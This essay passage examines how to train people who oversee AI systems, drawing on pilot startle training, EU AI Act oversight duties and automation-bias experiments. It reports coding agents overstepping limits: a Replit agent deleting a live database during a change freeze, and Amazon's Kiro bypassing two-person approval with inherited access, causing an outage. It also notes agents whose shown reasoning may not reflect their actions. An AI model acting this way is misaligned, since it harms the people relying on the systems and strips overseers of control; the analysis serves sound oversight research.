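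The improvement in collecting information was statistically significant, but instructors were scoring whether pilots called out what they observed, which is almost exactly what the second step tells them to do. The scores therefore show that pilots can learn the routine in a few hours, but not that it leads to better decisions, and most scenarios stopped before the pilots had finished deciding what to do. The before-and-after comparison also had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from extra time in the simulator.

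Straight after the course, 39 of the 44 pilots said they would probably or definitely use the routine. About two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine of them had experienced startle or surprise since the course, but only one of the nine had used the routine to deal with it. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition.

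A later survey had more encouraging results. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) questioned pilots at a large European airline that had introduced its own version of the routine in 2017. Of the 217 respondents who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 85 (39%) had used the routine, and 71 of those rated it moderately or very useful. The pilots thought it would help most after a lightning strike or a failure with no clear cause. Of the situations listed in the survey, the latter is the closest to an unforeseen failure.

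These figures show that many pilots will use a general routine outside the simulator, which the NLR follow-up had left in doubt. They are weaker evidence that the routine works, because only 239 of about 3,500 pilots answered the survey, and those who liked the method may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also judged the benefits themselves, and a minority thought the method had worsened things such as their decision-making or situational awareness.

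Some pilots said they didn't use the method because they felt an urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because the method is hardest to use when it would help most. They recommend shortening it and practising it in the most dangerous scenarios. Some pilots also found it hard to use when they had very little time, such as during an emergency landing.

Another approach is for pilots to steady the aircraft before they try to steady themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a set of callouts in which pilots bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80% and level the wings, and only then analyse the problem and choose what to do. Researchers tried the callouts in a scenario where the speed sensors iced over in cruise, much like the start of the Air France accident. The callouts resemble the drilled responses that Bainbridge thought could gain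 time, because pilots can begin them without knowing the cause. But they depend on the aircraft responding normally to its controls, and on United 232 it did not.

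## Training people to oversee AI systems

An overseer supervises an AI system and can approve, correct or stop what it does. The job has much in common with that of Bainbridge's operator. European law will soon require organisations to assign the job to people with suitable training, but does not specify what that training should contain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include biometric identification and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to notice and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the system's output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help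 overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not specify a syllabus or a test.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also softened a broader duty on AI literacy, so companies that previously had to ensure their staff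 understood AI well enough now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Bainbridge's problem applies to Article 14. A trainer can build a course from the limitations a developer knows about and describes. But that description would, almost by definition, leave out unexpected performance, so the course would not prepare anyone to detect it.

The amount of practice overseers get at work depends on their role. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a person who must approve an action before the system can take it, whom they compare to a gate, and a person who can intervene while the system acts without waiting for them, whom they compare to a switch. They place legally required oversight in the second group and argue that it demands real preparedness to intervene. Someone who approves every decision sees cases regularly, although the approvals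 may become a habit. Like Bainbridge's operator, a person who only watches gets little practice and has to take over suddenly.

### Why AI is harder to prepare for

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files or running programs, with little supervision between them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. If an agent chooses among 20 actions at each step, a ten-step task has about 10 trillion possible sequences, compared with 161,700 triple failures in the 100-component plant. Most of the sequences are harmless or nearly identical, but the trainer still has to work out which ones matter.

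What overseers learn can also go out of date quickly. A reactor behaves much as it did ten years ago, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the new model can make different mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that AI systems move quickly from development to use and that their accuracy can drift. They think such changes make it hard even to identify the skills an overseer needs.

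AI failures also seldom have a settled explanation that overseers could learn, whereas variable practice taught pilots a principle that the experimenters already understood. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, and the reasoning it displays may not reflect what drove its actions.

An AI system's errors may even change in response to its overseers, whereas the way a valve sticks does not depend on which failures operators have practised. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems further. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers will approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and that training on those approvals will produce more such plans. If so, the errors that overseers know how to catch would become rarer, while the ones they miss would remain. The paper does not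 measure how often this happens.

The possible failures differ in countless details, but they may fall into a small number of types. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 types, such as an agent going beyond what its user had delegated. They then checked 280 other records for incidents their search had missed and found 23, all of which fitted the existing types.

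This is encouraging for variable practice, because a trainer could draw varied examples from each of the 12 types. However, the sample is small. If one in ten missed incidents needed a new type, a sample of 23 would still contain none of those about 9% of the time. The types are also broad, so an overseer who has learned them knows what to worry about but not what it will look like on the screen.

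Another difficulty is that many overseers are not professionals. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervising machines studied trained operators and automation that did a fixed job. People now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language, and many of these users will never take a training course.

### Why AI is easier to practise on

Many AI tasks can wait. If something looks odd while an agent is drafting a report, the overseer can pause it with only a short delay. Much AI work therefore falls under Bainbridge's rule for systems that can be shut down easily and with little loss. The overseer need only recognise that something is wrong, which should be easier to teach than diagnosing it under pressure.

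Pausing works only if the overseer acts before the damage is done. Wang and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, and the company's founder found out afterwards. An overseer therefore needs to know which actions can't be undone and to require approval before the agent takes them.

Software also leaves records that a trainer can use. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. A trainer could replay a failed run to just before the mistake and ask the overseer what to do next. Unlike the instructors for Three Mile Island, a trainer with a good log does not need anyone to model the failure first, but somebody must have noticed the failure.

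Trainers can also run the real agent in a copy of the company's software, with invented data. This weakens Bainbridge's claim that unknown faults cannot be simulated, because the agent produces its own errors and nobody has to foresee or model them. If a particular error occurs in one run in 1,000, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Someone still has to find the error among those runs before trainees can learn from it. Errors that depend on real customers or passwords may never appear in the copy, and the company would have to repeat the exercise when it changed models.

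### Experiments with a faulty decision aid

Telling overseers about automation bias may do little to protect them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnoses by clicking on instruments to see readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

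All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in one session. In a second session they practised with the aid, and the experimenters warned everyone that it might fail and told them to check it. Half the students received only this warning. For the other half, the aid also failed to report two of the ten practice faults. Everyone then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults, in which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The researchers excluded one of the 24 students for not following instructions.

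When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently caught up after a single failure, but in real work that first failure might cause serious harm.

Practising with missed faults did not make the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the relevant instruments on average before acting on a diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair that the aid suggested, with almost no difference between the groups.

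Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 study in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper gave people wrong diagnoses during practice. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both studies, people became more cautious only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because people should distinguish between the reliable and unreliable parts of a system. They recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. This is practical for an aid that detects and diagnoses a limited set of faults, but for an AI agent that writes code, searches the web and sends messages, it requires a complete list of possible failures, which nobody has.

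The results don't rule out that training could teach a more general caution. Each student who experienced failures in practice met only one kind, while the pilots who had variable practice met several and could learn what those failures had in common. A better test for AI overseers would train them on several kinds of error and then present a kind not included in the training. It would also need larger groups, because this experiment had only about a dozen students in each and could easily have missed a slight increase in caution about one function after failures in another.

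Even direct practice has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the large improvement in the 2008 experiment, because some trained students still missed the failures they had practised. Modern AI may also be harder to doubt. A language model can add a fluent explanation to the kind of diagnosis and list of actions that the students' aid displayed, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluency as a sign of accuracy.

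### Planted errors and other proposals

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep overseers capable. They differ in how much they depend on someone having foreseen the failure.

Teaching overseers which errors to expect is the part of training that depends most on foreseeing failures. A course might explain that an agent can invent a source or misreport what a program returned. This should help with those errors, but the list will be incomplete, and a new model may make it obsolete. Overseers can also be taught to compare an AI system's claims with outside evidence, which is closer to a general strategy. An overseer who opens the cited document can discover a mistake without knowing what kind to look for.

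Planted errors, which a company deliberately puts into a system's output to see whether the overseer notices them, depend partly on foresight. If the overseer misses one, the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors also provide practice that normal work may not. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, of which one in 1,000 contains a real error, will see about one real error every 20 working days. Planting an error in one of every 100 outputs adds one every two days.

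However, somebody has to invent each planted error, and a good score applies only to errors of the same kind. Suppose an overseer catches 20 wrong amounts out of 20 in a set of invoices. The true rate of missed amounts could plausibly be as high as 14%, and the score doesn't measure whether the overseer would notice a payment from the wrong account. The decision-aid experiments suggest that overseers who watch for wrong amounts may not watch for wrong accounts, so a company should keep changing the kind of error it plants. It also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors that overseers miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

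Of the ways to train overseers, regular work without AI depends least on foreseeing specific failures. The overseer periodically does the underlying task unaided, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. An accountant who still prepares accounts can recognise a set that makes no sense, whatever caused the error. But knowing how to do the task helps only with failures that show up in the result. An accountant couldn't tell from perfect accounts that the agent that prepared them had also copied confidential files. Overseers also can't keep in practice at tasks they were never able to do.

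Some of the other proposals also work without a list of failures. Overseers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI system's recommendation, which makes the recommendation less likely to sway them. Auditors can compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues favour combining many such measures and call for research to evaluate them. The evidence for most of these measures currently comes from studies of related problems, not from trials showing that overseers catch unfamiliar failures.

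### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough to systems that keep changing.

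The 2008 experiment gives the objection some support, because most of the warned students adapted after missing one fault. Yet the wrong diagnosis at the end still fooled most of them. People can adapt to failures they discover, but an overseer who approves a mistake and never finds out can't learn from it.

Another objection is that better explanations and records will give overseers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues agree that good tools are necessary, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fully eliminate the fatigue of approving requests over a long session.

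The students' mistakes support this middle position. About 80% of those who carried out the wrong repair had not checked every relevant instrument, so a display that showed them the readings might have helped. The other 20%, only about three people, had seen everything they needed to reject the diagnosis but followed it anyway. Users may also resist some remedies, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

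Mitchell and colleagues argue that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in aligning AI systems with what people want that some expect will reduce the need for it. If AI systems improved but still made errors, overseers would also have fewer errors to practise on, which is Bainbridge's "final irony" again.

### The Kiro outage

Training of any kind may not help an overseer who never sees the decision. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, it inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

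Amazon had prepared for bad changes, since requiring a second person's approval is a standard protection against one engineer's mistake. The new factor was an agent that had the engineer's access and could make the change without that approval. More practice at reviewing changes would not have helped, because the change never reached a reviewer. The customers who lost the service could not have intervened either, because they had never dealt with the agent.

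Training might have helped earlier, when someone gave Kiro the task. An engineer who routinely asks what an agent can access and what it can do without approval might have restricted Kiro. This habit is a general strategy of the sort Bainbridge wanted, because it does not require the engineer to predict which bug fix will go wrong. Baum and Laux call setting limits before a system runs "anticipatory" oversight, and suggest that it may remain workable when agents act too quickly for anyone to correct them.

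The failure could have been foreseen, though. Engineers have long known that a program can do whatever its access allows, so the outage is closer to Davis-Besse than to an unknown fault. Amazon could also address it without relying on training, by making the second signature a technical requirement that no agent's access can override. That would stop an unapproved change even if nobody had foreseen the reason for it, although the two people signing would still have to recognise a bad change.
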